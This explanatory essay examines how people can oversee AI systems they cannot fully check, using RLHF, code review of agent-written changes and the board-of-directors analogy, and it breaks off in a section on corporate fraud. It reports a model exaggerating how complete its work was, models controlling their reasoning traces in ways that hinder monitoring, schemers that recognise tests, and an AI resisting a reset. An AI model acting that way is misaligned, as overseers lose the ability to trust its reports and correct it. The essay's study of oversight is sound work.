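# Supervising AI Systems That Humans Cannot Fully Understand: The Board-of-Directors Analogy and the Limits of AI Explanations

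## What does it mean to supervise an AI system?

Supervising an AI system means watching what it does, judging whether its work is good, and correcting the system when it isn't. Developers supervise a system while they train it, and the people who use it supervise it afterwards. The overseer is whoever judges the work, such as a contractor who rates a chatbot's answers, a programmer who reads code an AI wrote, or a committee that decides whether a hospital should keep using a diagnostic tool.

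Supervising an AI system is manageable as long as the overseer can check directly whether the work is right. When the work is too long, too fast or too specialised for that, the overseer has to rely on reports from the system itself or another AI, much as a company's board relies on its managers. Economists call it information asymmetry when the supervised party has information that the overseer lacks.

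Supervision is hardly a problem with an ordinary tool, since the user directs each step. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, expect highly capable AI systems to act more like "delegates", which take a request in plain language and make many decisions of their own in carrying it out. The people involved may know very little about the particular actions. Tallinn and Ngo argue that delegates will stay trustworthy only if people keep monitoring and evaluating them, but that competition discourages this because a system that never waits for a human decision is faster than a competitor's system that does.

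### Where human judgement enters training

A language model starts out as a text predictor. Developers adjust the billions of numbers inside the model until it gets good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The model can then continue almost any passage. But predicting web pages is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out about OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They hired about 40 contractors, whom they called labelers, and worked in three steps.

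The labelers began by writing good answers themselves. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Then came the rankings. For each of some 33,000 further prompts, labelers saw between four and nine answers from the model and put them in order of preference. From these rankings the team trained a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*. Only differences between the numbers matter. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

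$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A labeler should pick A half the time when the scores are equal, about 73% of the time when A's score is 1 point higher, and about 95% of the time when it is 3 points higher.

In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards answers with higher scores. The reward model replaced the human labelers at this stage, so no person rated the answers. The team also subtracted a penalty from the score when the language model drifted far from the version that imitated the demonstrations. Without a limit like this, a language model optimized strongly enough for high scores tends to find answers that the reward model rates well but people would not want.

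Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Developers still use human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks crowd workers do to help improve the company's models.

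All of this assumes that people can tell good outputs from bad, because the reward model learns only from what labelers picked. Labelers in the 2022 project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but their disagreement is less of a worry than the errors most of them share. Random errors mostly average out over tens of thousands of comparisons, whereas the reward model learns a shared error as a preference, and the language model then learns to satisfy it. This is why researchers single out hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

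Ouyang and colleagues ran into an early case when they asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. More capable models produce harder cases. In biology testing, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 almost never invents a citation but occasionally misrepresents what an earlier study concluded. A clerk can catch an invented citation, but catching a misrepresented conclusion takes someone who knows the field.

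But people can often judge what they can't do. Tallinn and Ngo give the example of a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from human evaluations, although humans could not demonstrate the movement well. They also warn that even if the reward is correct, a model may learn a different goal that correlated with reward during most of its training, and the two may diverge later. An overseer who looks only at outputs, however well they judge them, could miss this until it happens.

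### One code change and three gaps

Code review is an everyday example of supervision. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits, and a colleague reviews it before it goes in. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani attributes the success of this practice to the lucky fact that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An AI agent, a model that works through many steps with software tools, can produce a thousand lines of code in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

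Suppose an agent submits a 3,000-line pull request that changes how an online shop calculates sales tax. The reviewer may not understand the output, meaning what the code does and whether it charges the right tax on every order. She may not understand the agent's reasons, such as why it deleted an old rounding function instead of repairing it. She also may not understand the internal process, meaning the computation inside the model that produced the code.

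These gaps are independent. A patient reviewer who reads every line and works through the difficult orders by hand may be sure that the code is right and still not know why the rounding function was deleted. She will need that reason next month, when somebody proposes restoring the function. Another reviewer may know that the function was deleted because the old code rounded twice and lost a cent on some orders, but he can't follow all 3,000 lines, so he can't say whether the new code does what it should. Neither reviewer knows anything about the model's internal process, and they wouldn't know a human colleague's either. A specialist in interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, might find the activity that led the model to delete the function without being able to say what consideration it represented, and without knowing anything about sales tax.

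Code reviewers are already shifting their attention from the code to the reasons for it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of the 322 who answered questions on how reviewing had changed, 71% said their own reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Fifty-six percent said they put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem.

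Some interviewees welcomed part of this shift because they trusted AI review to clear up small defects, which left them free to think about design. Others were forced into it, since the volume and size of AI-assisted changes can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. People who used AI to review did not report less difficulty keeping up. These are self-reports from a single company, so they are better evidence of how the work feels than of how many defects get through.

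A smaller survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders had similar results. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, which is a reason to treat the numbers with caution.

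### Oversight and control

Understanding a bad change is of little use to a reviewer who cannot block it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight, which laws and standards tend to conflate. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage or give people incentives to avoid future failures.

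For the tax code, control would include a rule that keeps the agent out of the payment records, a set of tests that the change must pass, and a person who can refuse to merge it. An audit of last month's merged changes would be oversight, as would a policy on which changes need a human reader. Oversight can prevent harm only when it is paired with a control. For example, an alarm about strange orders helps if somebody can switch off the new code.

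The distinction between an AI system and its human oversight is not always clear. According to Manheim and Homewood, an automated production line with a human inspector at the end can be described either as a machine with separate oversight or as one larger system that includes a human. They leave the choice to management, but ask management to document which description it chose and what the inspector can achieve. They are wary of the phrase "human in the loop" because some of these humans are there only to meet a formal requirement, in a process that was never designed to give weight to their judgement.

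Their central requirement for oversight is the ability to detect failures, which depends on understanding. A review can miss a mistake because reviewers are fallible or because they lack the understanding to find that type of mistake. More reviewing helps only with fallibility, they note. In their example of AI-written code, developers can test the code and sometimes prove things about it, but watching changes to a complex system in real time is not meaningful oversight, since even the people who build such systems often don't know what a change will affect. This objection applies less to a review before merging, which can take as long as it needs unless a backlog builds up.

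In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight more broadly, as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, which includes much of what Manheim and Homewood call control. The definition matters because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The two papers are close in substance. Gaube and colleagues hold that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something needs doing and have the power to do it. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives people the responsibility without that power.

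### What the overseer has to go on

An overseer who cannot judge an AI's work directly can ask for an explanation. Here, "explanation" means any account of an AI's output or behaviour, given by that AI or another one, and there are four kinds.

The easiest information for a supervisor to get is a self-report, such as the note an agent attaches to its pull request, but it comes from the agent whose work is being judged. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, when used in the company's own research and engineering, often exaggerated how complete its work was and stated guesses as facts even when they were easy to check. It was still less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

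A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In the tax case, it might include a failing test, a suspicion about rounding and a decision to delete the function. Because the model writes the trace before the answer, the trace can help produce the answer, whereas a report written afterwards cannot. But models have some control over what they write in the trace. Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of their reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

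Another AI can also critique the work by reading the 3,000 lines and pointing to the places that look wrong. The overseer no longer has to take the author's word, but does have to decide whether the critic is right.

The fourth kind is a reading of the model's internal activity, which interpretability researchers produce by examining the numbers inside the network as it runs. This reading doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, but it does depend on the tool that turns the numbers into something a person can read. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues measured whether a model's statements were true rather than whether the model was honest, because they had no way to infer what it believed. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1 includes analyses of the model's internals.

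An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It can be either, both or neither. Suppose the agent deleted the rounding function because that was the quickest way to make a failing test pass. The note "removed for consistency with current accounting practice" would be plausible but unfaithful, and a reviewer might well find the true account less convincing. The overseer can tell whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but not whether it is faithful. Finding out how often AI explanations are faithful requires experiments.

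### What AI agents can do in late 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the number of hours a human expert would need for tasks that the model should complete half the time. The agents are usually several times faster than the experts. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

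The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, so this does not mean an agent can do any two days of professional work. METR found that performance drops substantially when it scores the work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. In its review of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September, METR found the model especially strong where objective feedback is plentiful and still below expert level in research judgement. METR thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The best measurements of these systems therefore come from the tasks that are easiest to supervise, and are least informative about work where an overseer would most need help.

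Anthropic (2026) reported that its staff and systems merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. This comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because the May figure is an average and the September figure is close to a peak. The company's chart, which the developer Simon Willison reproduced in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), shows a high of 30,401 on September 9 and about 17,000 a day earlier that month. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May average. According to Willison's notes, an AI agent was already landing 65% of product engineering pull requests by July on the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People on that team still review critical changes by hand, but they increasingly leave the outer layers of the product to automated review.

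## What is the board-of-directors analogy?

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions and can dismiss the chief executive when things go badly. Directors don't run the company. They meet occasionally and learn most of what they know about the business from its managers. Some writers on AI see this arrangement as a way for people to stay in charge of systems more capable than themselves. Others think it shows how people could lose control of those systems while remaining formally in charge.

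### The hopeful version

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the hopeful version in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, *Ilya Sutskever* (2020), released on May 8 of that year. In the part that appears in AI Podcast Clips' *How to Build AGI?*, Fridman asked what Sutskever would do if he had created an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as intelligent as a human. The language model they mentioned was GPT-2, so they were speculating about a system that nobody could yet build.

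Sutskever said he liked to imagine humanity as the board members of a company "where the AGI is the CEO". Each city or country would have an AGI to represent it. Its residents would vote on what the AGI should do, and the AGI would do it.

Fridman added that a board can always fire the CEO. Sutskever's equivalent was a reset button that would "rerandomize the parameters". The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, so setting them to random values would erase everything the system had learned. This is harsher than firing a CEO, because a company still has people who know how it works, while a city that reset its AGI might have nobody who knew how to take over what the AGI had been running.

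When asked whether it would always be possible to press the button, Sutskever took this as a question about whether people can control the AI systems they build. He answered that it is definitely possible to build systems that want their humans to control them, and compared these systems to parents, who are glad to feed and dress their children and want them to succeed. As one example of how to build them, he suggested that developers could separately train a component to internalize human judgements of different situations, then use it to supply the goals of a more capable system. This component resembles the reward model that OpenAI later trained on labelers' rankings, and would pick up people's shared errors in the same way.

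Sutskever wanted a system that cares about people and lets them reset it, but the comparison with parents supports only the first part. Parents want their children to flourish, but they don't let a four-year-old overrule them about bedtime. A system with a parent's motives might look after people very well and still resist a reset.

Sutskever and Fridman also left out how the voters would find out what their AGI had done. The sceptical version starts from that gap.

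### The sceptical version

No single author appears to have stated the whole sceptical argument about AI. Several have published parts of it, and in terms of a company the parts fit together like this:

1. The board learns what the company is doing mainly from management's reports.
2. The board cannot check most of what the reports contain.
3. Management decides what goes into the reports and how to present it.
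4. Therefore the board keeps its formal authority, but real control passes to management.

When the analogy is applied to AI, the overseer is like the board and the AI system is like management. For example, the reviewer of the 3,000-line change to an online shop's sales tax can't follow most of the code. She knows the change mainly through the note that the agent attached, and the agent chose what to put in it. She can still refuse to merge the change, but if she decides by reading the note, the agent has largely made the decision.

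Cullen and Brennan's 2017 review of research on company boards uses an older definition of control, which Manheim and Homewood repeat: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A board that can fire its CEO formally has this capacity. The sceptic replies that the power to stop something doesn't help people much if they can't tell when to use it.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) comes closest to stating the analogy in full. It considers whether a superintelligent AI could hold a limited role in government. Democracies already delegate decisions to central banks and constitutional courts. Rost argues that this works because those who delegate can monitor the institution, assess its performance and take the power back. With an AI far more capable than people, the relationship could reverse, because the AI would understand people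 much better than they understood it.

Rost checks the idea against six requirements, such as accountability and the ability to correct or shut down the system, and finds structural failures on four. Rost also finds that requirements that act as separate checks on a central bank start to fail together when the gap in ability is extreme, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. This applies directly to boards, which may be able to question their managers, cut their bonuses and dismiss them. These powers look like separate safeguards, but directors with only one set of reports would base all three on the same bad information.

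*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at competition. It argues that companies replace human managers with AI because holding back would put them at an immediate economic disadvantage. AI-managed operations then move so fast that only more AI can keep up, and AI systems end up with effective control even though nobody intended to give it to them. The paper compares AI infrastructure to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption. On this account, Sutskever's reset button could work perfectly and still be too disruptive to use.

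*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a law paper that also uses a tax example, discusses actual boards. A company's directors could decide whether an algorithm is accurate enough to update its own knowledge base, or whether human tax specialists should double-check the revisions. According to the paper, if the algorithm is better than the specialists, the directors could probably fulfil their duties without any human check. They would monitor whether the algorithm stays better than people. The paper predicts that the need for directors' oversight "will erode" as machines improve.

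The paper argues that directors who defer to a better algorithm are doing their job properly, though a sceptic would call this a loss of control. But the directors still need a way of knowing that the algorithm is better. If their evidence is an accuracy report that the algorithm produced, they have the original problem again. The paper also cites a legal scholar's view that boards which delegate decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it, so the law may preserve their formal authority even if nobody is in a position to use it.

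### Control without comprehension

The argument has a gap. Suppose management writes every report and the board can check almost none of them, but all of them happen to be honest and clear. Then the board knows what it needs to know and has not obviously lost anything.

*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay about a future worth aiming for, describes such a case. Alice is the CEO of a company that runs a superintelligent AI called SuperMind, and she cannot understand the details of what her company does. Although she is a CEO, she corresponds to the board in Sutskever's analogy because she is the overseer. Her assistant Bob, a copy of SuperMind, spends the night working out how to explain the latest research to her. In the morning he takes her through models and demonstrations, changing them as she asks questions, until they arrive at a few key decisions that are hers to make. The essay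 describes Alice as "meaningfully in control".

Her control depends on working at the right level of abstraction. The essay compares her to a consumer who has no idea how to make a product but can often tell when it doesn't work. She needs to know how SuperMind's actions will affect the things people care about, but she doesn't need to understand the rest. *What Success Might Look Like* illustrates the mistake of working at the wrong level with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The clients understood their business goals but went wrong by dictating a technical solution they didn't understand.

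As a safeguard beyond Bob's own reports, AIs from a different company check his work and question him about his intentions. A human liaison officer, Charlie, also talks to Bob. According to the essay, Charlie could never catch a superintelligent AI that meant to deceive him, so another AI would have to do that. Charlie's role is to provide the regular human feedback that the AIs need to keep their values on course.

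Alice's situation fits the sceptic's premises almost completely. She depends on Bob's account, can't verify most of it, and Bob has spent all night shaping it. The essay even supposes that AI controls the information through which people know the outside world. Alice stays in control because Bob wants her to understand, and because the other AIs would object if he didn't. The sceptical argument therefore also needs the premise that the reports serve some purpose other than helping the board to understand.

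A sceptic could instead draw a weaker conclusion, that the board has control only as long as management wants it to. This is true of Alice, because the essay is set at a time when people "can no longer force" AI to do anything off-script. Whether it matters depends on what one wants from control. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if anyone has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if nobody ever uses it. By that standard, even a perfectly benevolent Bob is a problem. Someone who cares mainly about whether things go well and people's wishes get carried out could be content with Alice's position.

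The essay also assumes that the main technical problems are solved, that a global institution manages AI risk, and that training gives nearly all powerful AIs a common core of values. Even then, Alice has to work hard, and the system would eventually fail if everyone in her position stopped trying. *What Success Might Look Like* calls all of this a target and does not predict that it will happen.

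*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a less futuristic case for the same kind of control. It argues that as automation spreads, human agency may depend less on approving each action and more on keeping authority over objectives, operating boundaries and the procedures for intervening. Delegation can stay accountable if people have the information, competence, resources and authority to challenge decisions and end arrangements they find unacceptable. Sutskever's board has the authority, but the sceptic doubts that it would have the information or the competence to use it.

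### Choosing the CEO

If everything depends on having a Bob, people need a way to identify him. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* retells an analogy about this choice from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire a CEO, who will also manage the child's wealth and daily life. There are no résumés or references, so the child has to judge applicants by an interview or work trial of the child's own design. Some of the many applicants are saints, who really want to help. Some are sycophants, who will keep the child happy in the short run even when that does harm later. The rest are schemers, who want the money and power.

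All three types could give the same answers in the interview. Training on human feedback has the same weakness, since a sycophant is by definition good at getting high ratings. A work trial might not help either, because the child sees how candidates behave while they can still be turned away and has to guess how they'll behave once they run everything. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters before he gave up the throne.

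The same essay uses the story to describe three hopes. The child might be able to read minds, which stands for studying an AI's internal activity. The child could limit what the new CEO knows or is allowed to do. Or the candidates could criticise each other, so that the child would need to verify only some basic facts to find the best one. The essay makes no claim about how the hopes and difficulties balance out, and expresses little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

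Comparing a human overseer to an eight-year-old understates what overseers can do. Many are experts in at least part of the work, and a developer can repeat the interview thousands of times under different conditions. The analogy is more convincing for the gap in ability that might exist later than for the one that exists now.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler objects to imagining weak humans facing a united group of highly capable AIs. He points out that human organisations are already superhuman entities, and asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligence. In Cotra's story, such conditions would give the schemers reasons to expose one another.

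### The slow CEO

In his paper *Control Inversion*, summarised by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that even well-meaning staff might end up taking control from a boss who is too slow. In his analogy, you are the human CEO of a human company, but you live at one-fiftieth of its speed. While you sleep for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. A one-hour meeting with you takes your staff more than a working week. They can't keep stopping for you, so they develop procedures for getting things done without you. Clark, who works at Anthropic, found the analogy "quite persuasive".

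The slow CEO could be as clever as anyone in the company and have honest staff. Every report could be accurate when written but out of date by the time the CEO had read it. The story therefore leads to the sceptic's conclusion without any premise about bad aims, although Aguirre thinks diverging goals would make matters worse. He also believes the gap between people and a superintelligence would be in complexity and depth of thought as well as speed. In the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human, he asks how we could control something we can "neither understand nor predict".

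METR finds that current agents are several times faster than human experts on its tasks, well short of fifty times. Separately, if a person needed ten minutes to review each of the 17,000 code changes that Anthropic merged on an ordinary day in early September, the company would need about 350 full-time reviewers. A large company could hire that many, but extra reviewers don't help when each decision depends on the one before, because a group can't follow a single chain of decisions any faster than one person can.

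The CEO could also order the company to wait at certain points. That would work, but it would delay the company, and the delay would hurt more if competitors didn't wait. Aguirre's analogy is therefore partly a claim about economics, and it is weaker if the companies can agree to slow down together.

### What would count as evidence against the argument?

The premises about reports are empirical, and they can be true in one workplace and false in another.

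An organisation could test the claim that overseers depend mainly on what the AI tells them by checking how its last hundred serious failures came to light. If most surfaced through customer complaints, bank records or tests that no AI wrote, the claim is false for that organisation. Manheim and Homewood give the speedometer as an example of a device that makes oversight possible. It is more accurate than the driver's own sense of speed, and the driver can't check it by eye, yet nobody in the position of management writes what it displays. The sceptical argument weakens as overseers gain more instruments like this.

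The claim that overseers can't check most of the reports is open to experiment. Researchers could plant known errors in an AI's work and count how many the overseers find with their usual time and tools. A high rate would count against the claim. Even a board that can't check *most* reports may be all right if it can check a random few. If a fraction *p* of reports are false, and the board thoroughly checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false report is

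$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 3% of reports are false and an overseer checks 100, the chance of finding at least one false report is about 95%, so a habit of misreporting would soon be discovered. But if only one report in 10,000 is false, the same 100 checks have about a 1% chance of finding one, which is too low if the false report concerns something catastrophic. The calculation also assumes that a thorough check always finds the truth, which an overseer without enough expertise can't guarantee.

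Management inevitably shapes its reports, since somebody has to decide what to include. The claim worth testing is that this shaping misleads. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 often exaggerated how complete its work was, which supports the claim, though Anthropic could only find this because people were able to check. Reports that kept matching independent records, even when the truth earned the system a worse rating, would be evidence against the claim.

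The premise about aims is the hardest to refute, because a system that reports honestly in every test may be either one of Cotra's saints or a schemer that recognises tests. Researchers would have better evidence if the system also reported honestly when it had no sign that anyone would check, or if they could reliably read its goals from its internal activity.

The conclusion is partly a matter of definition, but some of it can be tested. One test is whether the system would have acted differently if its overseers had wanted something different. Another is whether they would have found out and stepped in if it had done its work badly. A board could pass the first test and fail the second. The number of proposals a board rejects doesn't show whether it passes either, since a board that approves everything may have given up, or may have a manager who only brings it good proposals. An organisation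 could learn more by switching off its AI system for a week to see whether it can still manage without it.

AI Impacts, a project that collects arguments about the risks of AI, lists more general evidence against the sceptics. People don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions in carrying out their will. A driver who follows a navigation app at every turn still chose the destination and will notice on arrival if it's the wrong place. The online shop's tax code is a harder case because the owner may not learn of an error until an audit three years later.

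## How do company boards oversee managers who know more than they do?

Company directors never know as much about the business as its managers do. They rely on shared interests and outside checks, and economists have worked out in some detail when each helps.

### Principals and agents

Economists call someone who delegates work the principal, and whoever does the work the agent. The agent has their own aims and usually knows more about the job, so the principal can't be sure of getting what they wanted. A chief executive might prefer a bigger company to a more profitable one, and will know more than the shareholders about whether an acquisition made sense. A large company has at least two layers of this problem, because shareholders delegate to directors and directors delegate to managers.

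Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the problem its standard form in 1976 by defining the cost of delegation as the sum of three costs. The principal pays to monitor the agent, and the agent pays to reassure the principal, for example by hiring an auditor. The third cost is the loss from decisions the agent still makes that the principal wouldn't have made. Preventing all of them would cost more than it saved, so a sensible principal accepts some.

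In *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight*, Cullen and Brennan quote a footnote in which Jensen and Meckling explain that they use "monitoring" to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules, as well as watching managers. Such controls suit a board that knows less than its managers, because it can cap spending without understanding what they would have bought.

### Formal and real authority

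*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). One of its examples is a board and its management.

In their model, an agent proposes one of several projects that all look the same to anyone who hasn't studied them. At least one would be a disaster. A principal who has studied the projects picks the one that suits her best. If she hasn't, her best option is to accept the agent's proposal, because choosing a different project blindly would risk disaster. The agent then has real authority over a decision that is formally hers.

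Let *B* be the profit from the principal's best project, *E* the chance that she has informed herself, and *e* the chance that the agent has. The agent's favourite project earns her a fraction α of *B* on average. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

Suppose directors study one proposal in five, managers are always well informed about the projects, and the managers' favourite projects earn 70% as much as the best ones would. The board then gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76% of the possible profit, while approving four proposals out of five without studying them. If the managers' favourites earned 80% instead, the total would rise to 84%. To gain as much by studying more proposals, the directors would have to study nearly half of them.

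The more a principal studies, the less reason her agent has to look for good projects, because his research affects the outcome only when she is uninformed. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best organisations always run with overloaded principals. Urgency has a similar effect to overload, since directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have no choice but to approve it.

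This supports the sceptic's inference that a board has lost real control if it can't check its reports. But it also shows that the harm from losing control depends heavily on how far the managers' interests differ from the board's.

### How much can an interested expert convey?

Directors who haven't studied a proposal can still ask the managers about it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who wants a slightly different outcome.

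Suppose a board must decide how much to spend on a factory. The right amount could be anything from zero to $100 million, and every figure is equally likely as far as the board knows. The chief executive knows the right amount but always wants to spend $5 million more. Nobody can check what the chief executive says. If the board believed the figure it heard, the chief executive would add $5 million. If the board then subtracted $5 million, the chief executive would add $10 million, and so on. The board therefore can't rely on any exact figure the chief executive gives.

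It can rely on a rough one. The most informative arrangement has three possible reports, and the board responds to each by spending the midpoint of the range:

| Report | Right amount | Board spends |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | $0 to $13.3 million | $6.7 million |
| "Medium" | $13.3 million to $46.7 million | $30 million |
| "Large" | $46.7 million to $100 million | $73.3 million |

A chief executive who knows that the right amount is $20 million wants to spend $25 million. Reporting "medium" gets $30 million and reporting "large" gets $73.3 million, so the chief executive does best by honestly reporting "medium." The boundaries between reports fall where the chief executive is indifferent between them. When the right amount is $13.3 million, for example, the chief executive wants $18.3 million, which is halfway between the $6.7 million and $30 million that the two neighboring reports would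 get.

The general case follows from this indifference. Let the right amount run from 0 to 1, let the expert want *b* more than that, and let both sides lose the square of the distance from what they want. Call the boundaries *a*₀ = 0, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, up to *a*ₙ = 1 for the last of the *N* intervals. At each boundary in between, the expert's ideal must lie halfway between the two neighbouring midpoints, which gives

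$$a_{i+1} - a_i = (a_i - a_{i-1}) + 4b$$

So each interval is 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the first has width *w*, then *N* intervals have a total width of *Nw* + 2*N*(*N*−1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* has to be positive, *N* messages are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

At *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the expert can use at most three. At *b* = 0.25 or more, the expert cannot use even two messages and so conveys no information.

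Because the intervals grow, reports are vaguer in the direction of the expert's bias. When an expert who likes to spend reports "small", the report is quite precise. The choice of words is arbitrary, and Dean (2017) notes in *Cheap Talk* that the names of football teams would work as well. There is always an equilibrium in which the expert babbles and the board ignores the reports, so a small bias makes communication possible but doesn't guarantee it.

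Using Crawford and Sobel's result, Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, give the average squared error that remains after the best possible report:

$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}$$

For the factory, the typical error (the square root of this) falls from about $29 million with no report to about $13 million with one. But if the board let the chief executive decide, the error would always be $5 million. In this uniform example, handing over the decision is better than listening to advice whenever the bias is small enough for the advice to convey any information, because the second term alone is then at least *b*². A board can therefore have good reason to give up real authority.

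That conclusion depends on the board knowing how biased its chief executive is. Directors who assume a bias of $5 million when it is actually $40 million would give away far more than they meant to. The board in the model gets a vague answer but is never fooled, so the model leaves out much of what a sceptic worries about.

### Evidence and rivals

The factory example is a model of cheap talk, in which the speaker faces no penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with a very different family of models, in which the speaker can withhold facts but can't lie about them.

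Suppose the chief executive now wants the largest factory possible and has an engineer's estimate that anyone could verify. If the estimate is $100 million, the chief executive will show it to the board. A board that sees no estimate can therefore rule out $100 million, so a chief executive with an estimate of $95 million will want to show that too. The same reasoning applies to each lower estimate, until a board that sees no estimate can conclude that it is as low as it could be. The board therefore learns the estimate in every case, even though the directors know nothing about factories.

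Directors do need to know that the estimate exists. Adams and Ferreira point out that directors spend little time in the company and may not know what information to ask for. Punishing silence makes little sense if a chief executive often has nothing to report.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that rivalry between managers can help a less sophisticated board. Suppose the chief executive wants a large factory, the finance director wants a small one, and both have the same verifiable evidence. Whenever the board leans too far one way, one of them has a reason to produce the fact that corrects it, so the board doesn't have to work out what either is hiding. Proposals for debate between AI systems build on a similar idea. But if both executives' bonuses grow with the size of the company, neither has a reason to bring up the evidence for a small factory.

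### Why managers tell a strict board less

In Adams and Ferreira's model, unlike in the discussion so far, the chief executive has reason to fear an informed board. Directors have two conflicting jobs, and they depend on the chief executive's information for both. They advise the chief executive, who likes advice because it improves decisions. They also monitor the chief executive, which here means trying to impose the project they prefer.

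The chief executive first decides whether to tell the board which set of projects is worth investigating. A board that knows this can find out which project is best and give better advice, but it also has more to gain from taking over the decision and tries harder to do so. A more independent board tries harder still, because its directors' careers depend less on the chief executive. The chief executive therefore tells the board everything if its independence is at or below a certain threshold, and nothing if it is above.

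Shareholders sometimes do best with a friendlier board, one that is as independent as it can be without the chief executive refusing to talk to it. In other cases, they may accept a strict board that knows less. But when the board has almost no other source of information, they never choose one that the chief executive won't talk to. Another solution, used in several European countries, is to have one board advise and another monitor, so that the chief executive can confide in the advisers without giving the monitors information to act on.

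Giving directors their own information isn't a simple remedy either. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) gives the decision-maker in Crawford and Sobel's model an independent but imperfect source of information and finds that this can make the expert's reports less informative.

These results are theoretical, and Adams and Ferreira admit that it would be hard to test directly how much managers tell their boards. Large studies of companies have generally found no systematic link between board independence and performance, which is compatible with the model but doesn't confirm it. In a survey of the research, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach explain that who sits on a board and what the board does are determined together, so the results of many studies reflect both how companies choose directors and what those directors then achieve.

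### Who detects corporate fraud?

We have better evidence on how outsiders find out that managers have been lying. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 lawsuits that groups of shareholders filed against companies from 1996 to 2004. They kept American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed suits that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each alleged fraud.

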